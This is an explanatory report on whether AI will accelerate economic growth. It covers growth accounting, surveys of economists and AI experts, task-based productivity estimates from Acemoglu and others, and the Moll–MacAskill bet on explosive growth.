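# What evidence would change economists' minds about AI-driven growth acceleration

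## What growth acceleration means and how it is measured

Economic growth is the increase over time in the quantity of goods and services that an economy produces. Growth acceleration means a lasting rise in the growth rate of real GDP per person above its long-run rate, which in the United States has been about 2 percent a year since the late 19th century. Most economists expect artificial intelligence (AI) to raise growth somewhat, while many people in the AI industry expect growth of 10 percent a year or more. Some of this gap is real disagreement, but some comes from loose use of terms, because people can mistake a few good years for a permanent change, or a rise in productivity for a rise in output.

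### Output, productivity and the growth accounting identity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the sum of the value added in every industry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics handbook chapter *Office of Productivity and Technology* defines value added as the value of what producers ship minus the energy, materials and services they used to make it. The subtraction avoids counting flour twice, once at the mill and again in the bread. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes. Dividing by population matters because a country can double its GDP by doubling its population without making the average person richer.

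Labor productivity is real output per hour worked. It usually moves with GDP per person, but if people respond to better tools by working shorter hours, output per hour rises and GDP per person may not. Labor productivity also rises when firms give each worker more machinery. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that growth in measured capital and labor does not explain. Economists have called this residual a "measure of our ignorance". New technology raises TFP, but so do better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources to better uses, so a rise in TFP does not by itself show that AI is the cause.

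Robert Solow, an American economist, tied these quantities together in 1957 in what economists now call growth accounting:

output growth = capital share × capital growth + labor share × labor growth + TFP growth

The shares are the fractions of national income that go to owners of capital and to workers. They can serve as weights if markets are competitive, so that firms pay each input the value of what its last unit adds, and if doubling both inputs doubles output.

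Suppose the capital share is one third, close to the US average of 34.2 percent that Charles Jones (2015) gives for 1948 to 2000 in *The Facts of Economic Growth*. Suppose also that in some year capital grows by 3 percent, hours worked by 0.75 percent and TFP by 1 percent. Capital contributes 1 percentage point (one third of 3), labor half a point (two thirds of 0.75) and TFP 1 point, so output grows by 2.5 percent. Output per hour grows by 1.75 percent. TFP accounts for 1 point of that, and capital deepening, the increase in capital per hour worked, accounts for the other 0.75.

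The same arithmetic shows what 10 percent growth would require. If capital grew as fast as output, it would contribute 3.3 percentage points and labor half a point, leaving about 6.2 points for TFP. Jones's accounts for US private business imply that TFP grew roughly 1.3 percent a year from 1948 to 2013 in the same units, so it would have to grow nearly five times as fast. If TFP growth stayed at 1 percent instead, capital would have to grow by more than 25 percent a year. Both calculations hold the income shares fixed. Machines that could do most of what workers do would raise capital's share and change both results greatly, which is a large part of what the two camps are arguing about.

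### A higher level or a faster rate

An invention can make an economy permanently richer without making it grow permanently faster. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example. Better lighting raised output per hour, so productivity grew faster while the bulbs spread. Once every workplace had them, the gain in output per hour remained, but productivity growth returned to its earlier rate.

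While a technology is spreading, a one-time rise in the level of productivity looks the same in the data as a lasting rise in its growth rate. Axios' *What AI means for growth, incomes and inflation* (2023) gives an example. If AI makes cognitive work 30 percent more productive, and cognitive work is 60 percent of all work, overall productivity ends up 18 percent higher. Spread over ten years, that gain adds 1.7 percentage points a year to baseline growth of 1.5 percent. Productivity growth would more than double for a decade, then return to 1.5 percent.

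The table shows output per hour, starting at 100, under the baseline, the one-time gain, and a boost of the same size that never ends.

| | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1.5 percent a year | 116 | 135 | 211 |
| One-time gain of 18 percent over ten years | 137 | 159 | 248 |
| Same annual boost, lasting | 137 | 188 | 482 |

At year ten, the last two rows cannot be told apart from the productivity series alone. Only more years of data or a view about the mechanism could distinguish them. Mixed cases are also possible. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) reproduces a projection labeled "Level+Growth", which combines a gain in the level with an extra percentage point on the growth rate, on the theory that generative AI also speeds up innovation.

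*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects that AI will add 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.18 points in 2030 and about 0.2 points at the peak in 2032. After that, firms run short of profitable new uses and the boost fades to less than 0.04 points. This smaller boost persists only because the industries most exposed to AI were already growing faster than the rest and come to make up more of the economy. GDP is 1.5 percent higher in 2035 and 3.7 percent higher in 2075 than it would be without AI. This is growth acceleration in only the most technical sense. But the projection leaves out any effect of AI on innovation itself, which is the most likely source of a lasting change in the growth rate.

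Baily and colleagues describe two kinds of technology whose effects last longer than those of the light bulb. The electric dynamo kept improving and prompted further inventions, including a new factory layout, so one boost to growth overlapped with the next. The compound microscope made research itself more productive. They find that generative AI has features of both, which they consider encouraging. They also caution that its contribution to growth depends on how quickly the gains arrive, and that the gains from earlier technologies of this kind arrived slowly.

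### From multiples to annual rates

People often express expected growth as a multiple ("the economy will double"), while economists use annual rates. An economy that grows by a factor of *x* over *n* years grows at an average annual rate of *x*^(1/*n*) − 1. Doubling in 15 years takes average growth of 4.7 percent a year, and growing tenfold in 15 years takes 16.6 percent. Because growth compounds, the multiples are much further apart than the annual rates.

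| | Annual growth | Time to double | Multiple after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | about 2 percent | 35 years | 1.3 |
| Moderate acceleration | 3 to 5 percent | 23 to 14 years | 1.6 to 2.1 |
| Double-digit growth | 10 percent | 7 years | 4.2 |
| Explosive growth | 30 percent | under 3 years | 51 |

The rows in the table use different measures of growth. Trend growth is per person, double-digit growth refers to the total real GDP of an advanced economy, and explosive growth usually refers to the output of the whole world. Total growth exceeds growth per person by the rate of population growth, which averaged 0.76 percent a year in Western Europe and the United States from 1900 to 2006. This difference hardly matters when growth is 10 or 30 percent, but it matters a good deal at the lowest rates in the table. If population grows at 0.76 percent a year, total GDP growth of 3 percent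 is barely above trend.

The 30 percent figure comes from Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, written for the funder then called Open Philanthropy. World output has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, and Davidson asked whether it could grow ten times as fast. At that pace, the electrification of Britain and the United States, which ran from 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, tightened the definition by requiring world output in a given year to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not qualify.

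*The Great Inflection* (Clancy and Besiroglu, 2023), a published debate between an economist and an AI researcher, defines explosive growth slightly differently, as growth of at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. For US income per person, Clancy put this at 20 percent a year and calculated that ten such years would bring about as much progress as 90 years at the usual 2 percent. Ten years is a sensible minimum at that speed because output would have risen sixfold, and few people would care whether the change was in the level or the growth rate. Ten years is too short for a moderate acceleration, as the 18 percent example shows.

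### The historical record

US GDP per person rose from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, in constant dollars, and Jones finds the path remarkably steady. It grew by an average of 2.5 percent a year from 1950 to 1973, 1.82 percent from 1973 to 1995, and 2.55 percent from 1995 to 2001. Output per hour in private business grew by 3.0 percent a year from 1995 to 2000. Growth in GDP per person then fell to 1.72 percent a year from 2001 to 2007. The spread of computers and the internet therefore coincided with about six years of growth half a point above trend. According to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026), US productivity has grown by 1.8 percent a year over the past decade, and 2.5 percent would be a big increase, though it has happened before.

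In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Wynne and Derr (2025) extend the record to 2024 and find average growth of 1.9 percent a year, through two world wars, the Great Depression, electrification and computerization. Skeptics of acceleration rely heavily on this steadiness, but it does not show that electricity or computers did little. One reading that Wynne and Derr offer is that each new technology kept living standards rising at the old rate. On that reading, AI could be as important as electricity without visibly changing the growth rate, because growth would have slowed without it.

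The longer historical record gives some support to those who expect growth to accelerate. Jones's figures for Western Europe and the United States show income per person growing by 0.15 percent a year from 1500 to 1820, 1.24 percent from 1820 to 1900 and 1.94 percent from 1900 to 2006. Growth has thus sped up roughly tenfold before, although this took most of two centuries. Davidson goes back ten thousand years, when world output took perhaps 3,000 years to double, but concedes that the data for such periods are highly uncertain. The long record is a good reason not to treat 2 percent growth as a law of nature, but it is much weaker evidence about when growth might accelerate. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that US growth has been stable for 150 years but considers an acceleration from automating intelligence "distinctly possible".

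The fastest sustained growth on record comes from poorer countries catching up with richer ones. The *Growth Report*, a study of such episodes, lists 13 economies that have averaged at least 7 percent a year for 25 years or more since 1950. They include the "four tigers", Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. *Growth in East Asia* (Sarel 1995) calculates that the average South Korean in 1990 was 638 percent richer than his parents had been in 1960, against 72 percent for the average person outside Asia. *The Tyranny of Numbers* (Young 1994) shows total GDP in the four tigers growing by between 7.3 and 8.6 percent a year over the quarter century from 1966. Besiroglu, in the debate with Clancy, cited East Asian growth as evidence that double-digit rates have happened many times, which is true of single years but not of these 25-year averages.

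Young used growth accounting to find where that growth came from. In all four economies, TFP growth was well within the range of other countries after the war, at −0.3 percent a year in Singapore, 1.6 in South Korea, 1.9 in Taiwan and 2.3 in Hong Kong. Nearly all the rest of their growth came from increases in inputs. In Singapore, investment rose from 11 percent of GDP in 1960 to 47 percent in 1984, the share of the population at work rose from 27 to 51 percent, and the share of workers with at least some secondary schooling quadrupled.

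Young calls these "one-shot increases". A country can send most of its adults to work and its children to secondary school only once, and the United States did so long ago. A catching-up country can also install machines and methods that others have already invented, whereas an economy at the frontier, among the richest of its time, has to wait for someone to invent new ones. The tigers are therefore a poor precedent for the United States, but they do show that inputs growing fast enough can produce very rapid growth with ordinary TFP growth. Optimists argue that AI would turn labor itself into an input that investment can multiply. The tigers ran out of new workers, and economists still disagree about whether an economy with AI workers would run out of something else.

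### What GDP leaves out

GDP covers roughly what people pay for. When a chatbot is free, its benefit to users adds nothing to GDP beyond what the provider earns in other ways. GDP also leaves out most work that people do for themselves. Someone who uses AI to prepare a tax return instead of paying an accountant is better off, but GDP immediately falls by the accountant's fee. AI use outside work is common. Arnon cites a survey from the second half of 2024 in which 33.7 percent of adults had used generative AI outside work, while 26.4 percent of workers had used it on the job.

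GDP includes government and nonprofit services, but statisticians estimate the output of these services mainly from what their employees earn, so their measured productivity hardly changes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves them out of its main productivity figures for that reason. If AI helped a public school teach its pupils twice as much with the same staff, GDP would barely rise.

A large gain in welfare could therefore arrive with little growth acceleration. Such a gain would not make a forecast of explosive growth correct under Erdil and Besiroglu's definition, which refers to output as statistical agencies measure it, including new products.

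## What economists forecast and how confident they are

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey on how AI will affect the US economy, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. They had to give growth rates and probabilities, so the survey measures how unlikely economists think rapid growth is.

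The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts contacted completed it. Of the 69 economists, 43 work on growth and technological change and 24 on AI. Only two came from a list of well-known economists such as Nobel Prize winners. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and the researchers weighted the answers to correct for this. People willing to spend eight hours on AI forecasts are probably more interested in AI than the average economist, which if anything should have raised their forecasts.

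### Forecasts with and without conditions

Respondents forecast average annual real GDP growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, first without conditions and then assuming that AI reaches one of three levels of capability by the end of 2030. A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do it today. The scenarios did not specify whether anyone would be using AI for that work, so respondents had to judge that themselves. The table gives the economists' average probability for each scenario and their median growth forecasts.

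| Scenario | What AI can do by the end of 2030 | Probability | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take a skilled person a day | 39% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | Nearly all such jobs that take five days; robots wash dishes as fast as people | 47% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks better than people; years of research in months or days | 14% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
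| No condition | | | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The economists see a 61 percent chance of moderate or rapid AI progress, but they forecast economic growth of only 2.5 percent a year. That is still higher than most government and private forecasts for 2025–2029, which are close to 2 percent, and higher than the two long-run projections that Karger and colleagues use for comparison, in which growth falls to 1.3 and 1.6 percent by the late 2040s. If the population is then growing at 0.3 percent a year, total growth of 2.5 percent means 2.2 percent per person, slightly above the long-run rate. The rapid scenario would bring 3.2 percent per person, which is a clear acceleration but far below double-digit growth.

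The other groups gave similar answers, except in their long-run forecasts for the rapid scenario. The intervals in the next table run from respondents' median 10th percentile to their median 90th percentile, so they cover 80 percent of the probability.

| Group | Probability of rapid scenario | Growth 2045–49, no condition | Growth 2045–49, rapid scenario | 80 percent interval, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
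| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 16% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 18% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The upper ends of these ranges best show how likely economists think very fast growth is. In their unconditional forecasts for the late 2040s, three quarters of the economists put their 90th percentile at 6.9 percent or lower. They gave at most a one in ten chance to growth above that rate, and presumably less to growth above 10 percent. In the rapid scenario, a quarter of them put the 90th percentile at 10 percent or higher. A sizable minority of economists therefore consider double-digit growth possible if AI surpasses people by 2030, but most consider it unlikely even then.

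Under the rapid scenario, the economists' median forecast is for labor productivity to grow 4.0 percent a year in the late 2040s, half a percentage point faster than GDP. In that scenario, they also expect the share of adults in the labor force to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2050, and labor's share of income to fall from 55 to 45 percent.

### The reasons they gave

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, groups respondents' written explanations of their forecasts by theme. Economists most often cited slow and uneven diffusion to explain why advanced AI would raise growth so little, noting that electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to noticeably raise productivity. Others named shortages of energy and chips and the time needed to build data centers. "Power plants and robots need to be built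 first," one wrote about the years to 2030. Several economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

The forecasts are low partly for reasons that have little to do with AI. An aging population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change would reduce growth in all three scenarios, so they don't explain why the gap between the slow and rapid scenarios is only 1.5 percentage points in the late 2040s. A few economists thought the rapid scenario could itself damage GDP through mass departures from the workforce, social unrest or an AI catastrophe, which probably accounts for the low end of the 1 to 7 percent interval.

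The economists' forecasts of AI use also reflect a belief in slow diffusion. Generative AI assisted about 3 percent of US work hours in 2024. The economists expect it to assist 10 percent in 2030, and only 24 percent in the rapid scenario, where AI can by then do most work as cheaply and reliably as people. For 2050, they expect 62 percent in that scenario. Their growth forecast, however, rises only from 3.3 percent in the late 2020s to 3.5 percent in the late 2040s. If slow diffusion were all that held growth back, growth should pick up strongly as AI spreads. Either the economists expect other limits to remain once AI is widely used, or they expect growth to surge and subside in the 2030s, a decade for which the survey did not ask about growth.

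Respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh everything else. The more cautious economists did not dismiss this possibility. One expected moderate effects in general but wrote that faster AI progress "would be a game changer" for innovation.

The survey's design may also explain the cautious forecasts. Respondents saw the historical data for each question, and Karger and colleagues concede that this may have pulled the forecasts toward the past.

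### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

An economist might expect little acceleration because they doubt that AI will become very capable, or because they doubt that very capable AI would raise growth much. News of better models can remove the first doubt but does much less to remove the second, so it matters a lot which one economists have.

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Tom Cunningham, 2025) compiles 14 published forecasts. In twelve of them, AI adds between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points to annual growth, with the lowest estimate coming from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. The other two are growth rates of 18 and 30 percent a year. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh reach 18 percent by assuming that machines can do all work within 20 years. Epoch AI, a research group, reaches 30 percent by 2035 with a model in which growing computing power automates most tasks. These two are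 closer to "what if" calculations than to best guesses. Korinek and Suh also model a business-as-usual scenario, and Epoch's lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he does not predict average US growth of 30 percent over the next ten years.

Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". His list is consistent with this, as the forecasts range from modest growth when the author assumes modest AI to enormous growth when the author assumes full automation. But published forecasts cannot show whether he is right, because each author chose assumptions about both the AI and the economics. Karger and colleagues could separate the two because they asked the same people about growth under the same AI scenarios.

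They used a standard result, the law of total variance. Variance measures how widely possible outcomes spread around their average. If *Y* is growth and *S* is the scenario, then

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *S*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *S*])

The first term on the right is the average spread of growth within a scenario, and the second is the spread between the scenarios' average growth rates. Each term splits further into individual forecasters' uncertainty and the disagreement between forecasters. The researchers merged the slow and moderate scenarios here because they had asked for full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for growth with no scenario specified. The economists' GDP forecasts break down as follows.

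| Source of the spread | Share, 2030 | Share, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within the same scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will occur | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in the forecasts is uncertainty. The rest is disagreement, nearly all of it about how AI of a given capability would affect growth rather than how fast AI will progress. An economist at the 25th percentile gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7 percent, and one at the 75th gave it 20 percent. Since rapid progress adds about one point to growth by these economists' own median forecasts, that gap changes expected growth by only about 0.13 points. But when they all assumed rapid progress, the 25th and 75th percentiles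 of their growth forecasts for 2025–2029 were 2.9 and 4.5 percent, a difference of 1.6 points.

This example also shows a weakness of the method. Disagreement about capabilities can produce a large spread in growth forecasts only among people who think capabilities matter a lot for growth, and most of these economists do not. The same disagreement about the probability of the rapid scenario would produce a much larger spread among people who expected 20 percent growth in that scenario. The scenarios are also broad. Two economists who both assume rapid progress may imagine quite different AI systems, and the calculation counts any resulting difference in their forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was small, because the written explanations showed similar readings of the scenarios. The problem is probably worse for the 2050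 forecasts. The scenarios stop at 2030, so any disagreement about the following 20 years of AI progress is also counted in the second row of the table.

Cunningham may still be right about the gap between economists and the most optimistic people in the AI industry, few of whom are likely to be in the sample. But those two groups must also disagree about the economics. In one set of results from the Epoch model, world output grows by 12 percent a year when AI has automated only 40 percent of tasks, while the economists expect 3.5 percent even if AI surpasses people at most tasks. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), an article in the online magazine *AI Frontiers*, traces the range of forecasts to three disputes: whether AI will master harder tasks, whether institutions will let it spread, and whether it can automate innovation. Only the dispute about institutions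 is purely about the economy.

Better models alone should do little to change the surveyed economists' growth forecasts. If impressive new systems led them to double the probability of the rapid scenario, from 14 to 28 percent, their expected growth for 2025–2029 would rise by about 0.14 percentage points, based on their median forecasts for each scenario. Certainty of the rapid scenario would raise it by about 0.8 points. A larger revision would require evidence about the effects of capable AI, or AI so far beyond the rapid scenario that their forecasts for that scenario no longer applied.

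There is some evidence that they do behave this way. The survey closed in February 2026, so its answers predate the AI progress of the rest of that year. The closest substitute for a later wave is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a separate group of experts and members of the public who answered many of the same questions that month. The panel gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities than the original respondents had, but Karger and colleagues found little difference between the two groups' economic forecasts. This is only a rough test, because the respondents were different and the two surveys overlapped in time.

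### Expert panels and professional forecasters

Other polls of economists appear more optimistic, mainly because of their wording. The Clark Center's *AI and Growth* describes a late-2025 poll of leading American and European economists on whether AI would bring a "substantial increase" in the growth of real income per person over the next ten years. Weighted by the economists' confidence in their answers, 46 percent of the US panel agreed or strongly agreed, 47 percent were uncertain and 8 percent disagreed. The European figures were 44, 50 and 6 percent.

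The Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* defines a substantial effect in these polls as one large enough to make "a difference that matters for the behavior involved". Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, agreed with the statement and saw a more than 50 percent chance that AI adds at least half a percentage point to productivity growth. An economist could therefore agree that the increase will be substantial and still forecast GDP growth of 2.5 percent, far below double digits.

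In an earlier Clark Center poll, apparently from 2023, Richard Thaler asked why AI should raise growth when the internet and smartphones had not. Acemoglu wrote then that there was "no evidence" that firms could use language models effectively in production. In 2025 he was among the few panelists who disagreed with the statement, saying that applications able to raise productivity "aren't around yet". Eric Maskin expected a very substantial increase in growth eventually, but perhaps not within ten years.

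In a narrower flash survey in February 2026, the Clark Center (2026) asked 45 economists how the AI boom would affect inflation over the next two years. According to GlobeSt's *Trump's Fed Pick Faces Skepticism Over AI-Driven Growth* (2026), 58 percent expected an effect of 0.2 percent or less. An optimist who expects the large effects in the 2030s could give the same answer, so the result is weak evidence about growth acceleration. The US panel's most recent polls concern other matters, such as Social Security and defense procurement.

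Professional forecasters, many of whom work for banks and consultancies, have raised their expectations, but slowly. Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* tracks the median ten-year forecast of productivity growth in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which rose from 1.3 percent in 2023 to 1.8 percent in early 2026. Forecasters had lowered it to 1.3 percent in the first survey after ChatGPT's release, and they began raising it only a year later. The half-point increase is meaningful for a ten-year average and is about the size Blanchard had in mind.

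### Views from AI companies

None of the 14 forecasts in Cunningham's list comes from a company that builds AI. The company leaders whom Karger and colleagues quote talk about jobs, not growth rates. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects "whole classes of jobs" to disappear amid unprecedented wealth. In May 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested AI could push unemployment to 10–20 percent within five years. The economists expect 6 percent unemployment in 2030 even in the rapid scenario.

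Views in the wider industry seem less extreme. The survey's 52 AI experts include 27 people from AI companies, and the group's median growth forecast for the late 2040s, without assuming any particular scenario, is 3.0 percent. The AI experts stand out for the spread of their forecasts. For the rapid scenario, a quarter of them gave a median forecast of 10 percent or more, whereas three quarters of the economists gave 4.5 percent or less. The common view that economists and the AI industry are opposed therefore fits the industry's most optimistic quarter much better than its middle.

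### The bet between Moll and MacAskill

In August 2026, Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and the philosopher William MacAskill bet on explosive US growth against Andrew Ho and Benjamin Moll, an economist who, with Alex Imas, has argued against double-digit growth. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above its highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. Using the earlier peak as the baseline means that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, while Albanie and Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho.

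MacAskill would lose even if the US economy grew 10 percent a year for seven years, which would transform it. But a single extraordinary year would be enough for him to win, even if growth then returned to 2 percent.

The published terms describe the odds of 4 to 1 as an "implied probability" of 20 percent for fast growth. This is the break-even point, and not necessarily what either participant believes or a compromise between their beliefs. Someone who stakes $1 to win $4, and who gives fast growth a probability *p*, expects to gain 4*p* − (1 − *p*) dollars, which is positive only when *p* is above 20 percent. MacAskill could believe 25 percent or 90 percent, and Moll could believe 15 percent or 0.1 percent, and both would accept the same terms. *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls the bet a genuine disagreement, and its author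 would side with Moll.

The break-even point is 20 percent only if a dollar is worth the same to the bettors whether or not growth explodes. An extra dollar is worth less to people who are already rich, and explosive growth might make most people very rich. Let *m* be the value of a dollar in the fast-growth world relative to its value in the ordinary one. The fast-growth side then gains on average only if 4*mp* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, if *p* is greater than 1/(1 + 4*m*). If a dollar is worth half as much after explosive growth, the break-even point rises to 33 percent, and if it is worth a quarter as much, to 50 percent. MacAskill would then have to think the probability of fast growth was well above 20 percent to want the bet, and Moll could accept it while thinking fast growth fairly likely.

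How much this matters depends on when the money arrives and who receives it. The bet settles as soon as official figures show a qualifying quarter, when the average American may be only 15 percent richer than at the previous peak. If the value of a dollar falls in proportion to income, the break-even point is then only 22 percent. It is higher for a bettor who expects the boom to continue and make him several times richer. For someone who lives on wages and expects AI to reduce them, a dollar would be worth more in the fast-growth world, and the break-even point falls below 20 percent. The terms adjust the stakes for inflation, so the winnings keep their purchasing power, but a richer winner would still need them less. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or existential risk, so for him *m* depends on how much good such a charity could still do once explosive growth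 had begun.

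## Adding up savings task by task

Daron Acemoglu's growth forecast, the lowest published, comes from a formula short enough to work out by hand. Economists who expect ten times as much from AI use the same formula, so it is easy to see which of his numbers they dispute.

The formula rests on a theorem that the American economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When a technology makes some tasks cheaper, TFP rises by the sum of the savings, with each saving weighted by the task's share of GDP. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper he first released in 2024, applies it to AI in this form:

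TFP gain ≈ affected tasks' share of GDP × average cost saving on those tasks

Suppose contract review accounts for 1 percent of GDP and AI cuts its cost by 30 percent. The economy can then produce everything it did before with 0.3 percent fewer resources, so TFP rises by about 0.3 percent. Some lawyers will change jobs and some prices will move, but economists can ignore these effects if the change is small and markets work well. Workers and machines then already add about as much in one use as in another, so moving a few of them gains almost nothing. The estimate is also the same whether AI replaces the reviewer or helps them, because it depends only on how much the cost of the task falls.

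### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu estimated how much work AI could affect using a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who judged whether a large language model could greatly reduce the time each task takes. Economists call the tasks where it could "exposed", and these account for 19.9 percent of GDP.

Firms will not use AI everywhere it works, because it may cost more than the labor it saves. Maja Svanberg and colleagues had estimated that, at current costs, AI would pay for itself in only 23 percent of computer vision tasks. Acemoglu applied that figure to all exposed tasks and estimated that AI would change 4.6 percent of the economy's work within ten years.

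For the saving on each task, he averaged two experiments. In one, ChatGPT raised the productivity of professionals by 40 percent, and in the other, an AI assistant raised that of customer service agents by 14 percent. The average is 27 percent. This saving applies only to labor, which makes up 53.5 percent of the cost of exposed work. The calculation is therefore

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

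TFP ends up 0.66 percent higher after ten years, which adds just under 0.07 percentage points to annual growth. At an ordinary rate of 1 percent a year, TFP grows 0.66 percent in about eight months.

### Larger answers from the same formula

In *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with inputs based on their own reading of the evidence and got 0.68 percentage points a year. The MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, compares the inputs.

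| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks' share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labor cost | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labor's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | about 10 |

Exposure affects the result most, and it is also Aghion and Bunel's least well-supported input. Their 60 percent comes from a study of the abilities that occupations require, which is a looser test than whether AI can shorten a particular task. It is also a share of tasks, which they assume is similar to the share of GDP. With exposure of 20 percent and their other inputs unchanged, their estimate falls to 0.23 percentage points a year. A broad definition of exposure also makes a high average saving less plausible,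 because the experiments tested writing, customer chat and programming, which suit a chatbot unusually well.

They have a better case on profitability. By using 23 percent, Acemoglu assumes that AI will get no cheaper in ten years. Svanberg and colleagues calculated that if costs fell by 22 percent a year, which matches one estimate for the cost of computing, AI would be profitable in about half of the tasks by the end of the decade. If costs fell by 50 percent a year, it would be profitable in about 80 percent. All these figures are for computer vision, which may be a poor guide to language models.

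The savings estimates differ because they use different experimental results. Aghion and Bunel included a study in which programmers became 56 percent more productive. Acemoglu had left that study out because its task was so narrow. For the customer service agents, Aghion and Bunel used the gain of about 25 percent after a few months of practice, while Acemoglu had used the first month's gain of 14 percent.

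Aghion and Bunel got a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points by combining the lowest and then the highest values they considered reasonable. They also made an estimate based on past technology booms instead of tasks. European productivity growth was 1.3 points faster during the electrification of the 1920s than before the First World War, and US productivity growth was 0.8 points faster from 1996 to 2007 than in the preceding decade. An AI boom of similar size would add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. But this method assumes that AI will matter as much as electricity or computers, which is a large part of what the task calculation was meant to determine.

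Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, start from Acemoglu's method and feed the gains in each sector into a model of the whole economy. According to Karger and colleagues' summary, they find that AI adds 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth, and 0.4 to 1.3 points to labor productivity growth in countries with high exposure. A later version estimates a TFP gain of 0.3 to 0.9 points, according to the abstract reproduced by the Japanese blogger himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か?*. Even the highest of these estimates would leave US growth far below double digits.

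### What has changed since 2024

These inputs are old, since the exposure ratings describe what AI could do around the release of GPT-4 in 2023 and the experiments tested systems from that period or earlier. Acemoglu has since acknowledged that AI has improved but remains skeptical about its economic effects. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects posts from October 2026 in which he wrote that there was "no doubt that current AI models have impressive capabilities", but that AI companies might be building "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence". *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that he had said in April that widespread automation would not come in the next few years. The MIT Stone Center updated its calculator in November 2026 but still lists his original inputs. Aghion and Bunel have also repeated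 their 2024 figures, in the newspaper column *Ignore the doomsayers*.

Other economists have moved further. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. They consider annual GDP growth of 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely.

The best source of newer inputs is *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute. It uses the same theorem but splits the inputs slightly differently. The researchers estimate that AI affects 14 percent of paid work, based on records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude at work. They then assume, as a judgment, that people actually use AI for a tenth of that work. About 18 percent of US firms used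 AI in late 2025, but most used it for only a few tasks.

For the saving, they draw on field trials and on firms at the frontier of AI use, and assume a fall in cost of 0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms, or 26 to 36 percent. With a labor share of 60 percent, the TFP gain up to mid-2026 is

0.60 × 0.14 × 0.10 × (0.30 to 0.45) ≈ 0.0025 to 0.0038

This is 0.25 to 0.38 percent since the start of 2024, or 0.10 to 0.15 points a year. In two and a half years, the economy would already have received 40 to 60 percent of the gain that Acemoglu projected for ten years. Since AI use is still growing fast, his total will probably prove too low, but today's inputs are far below what would make it ten times too low.

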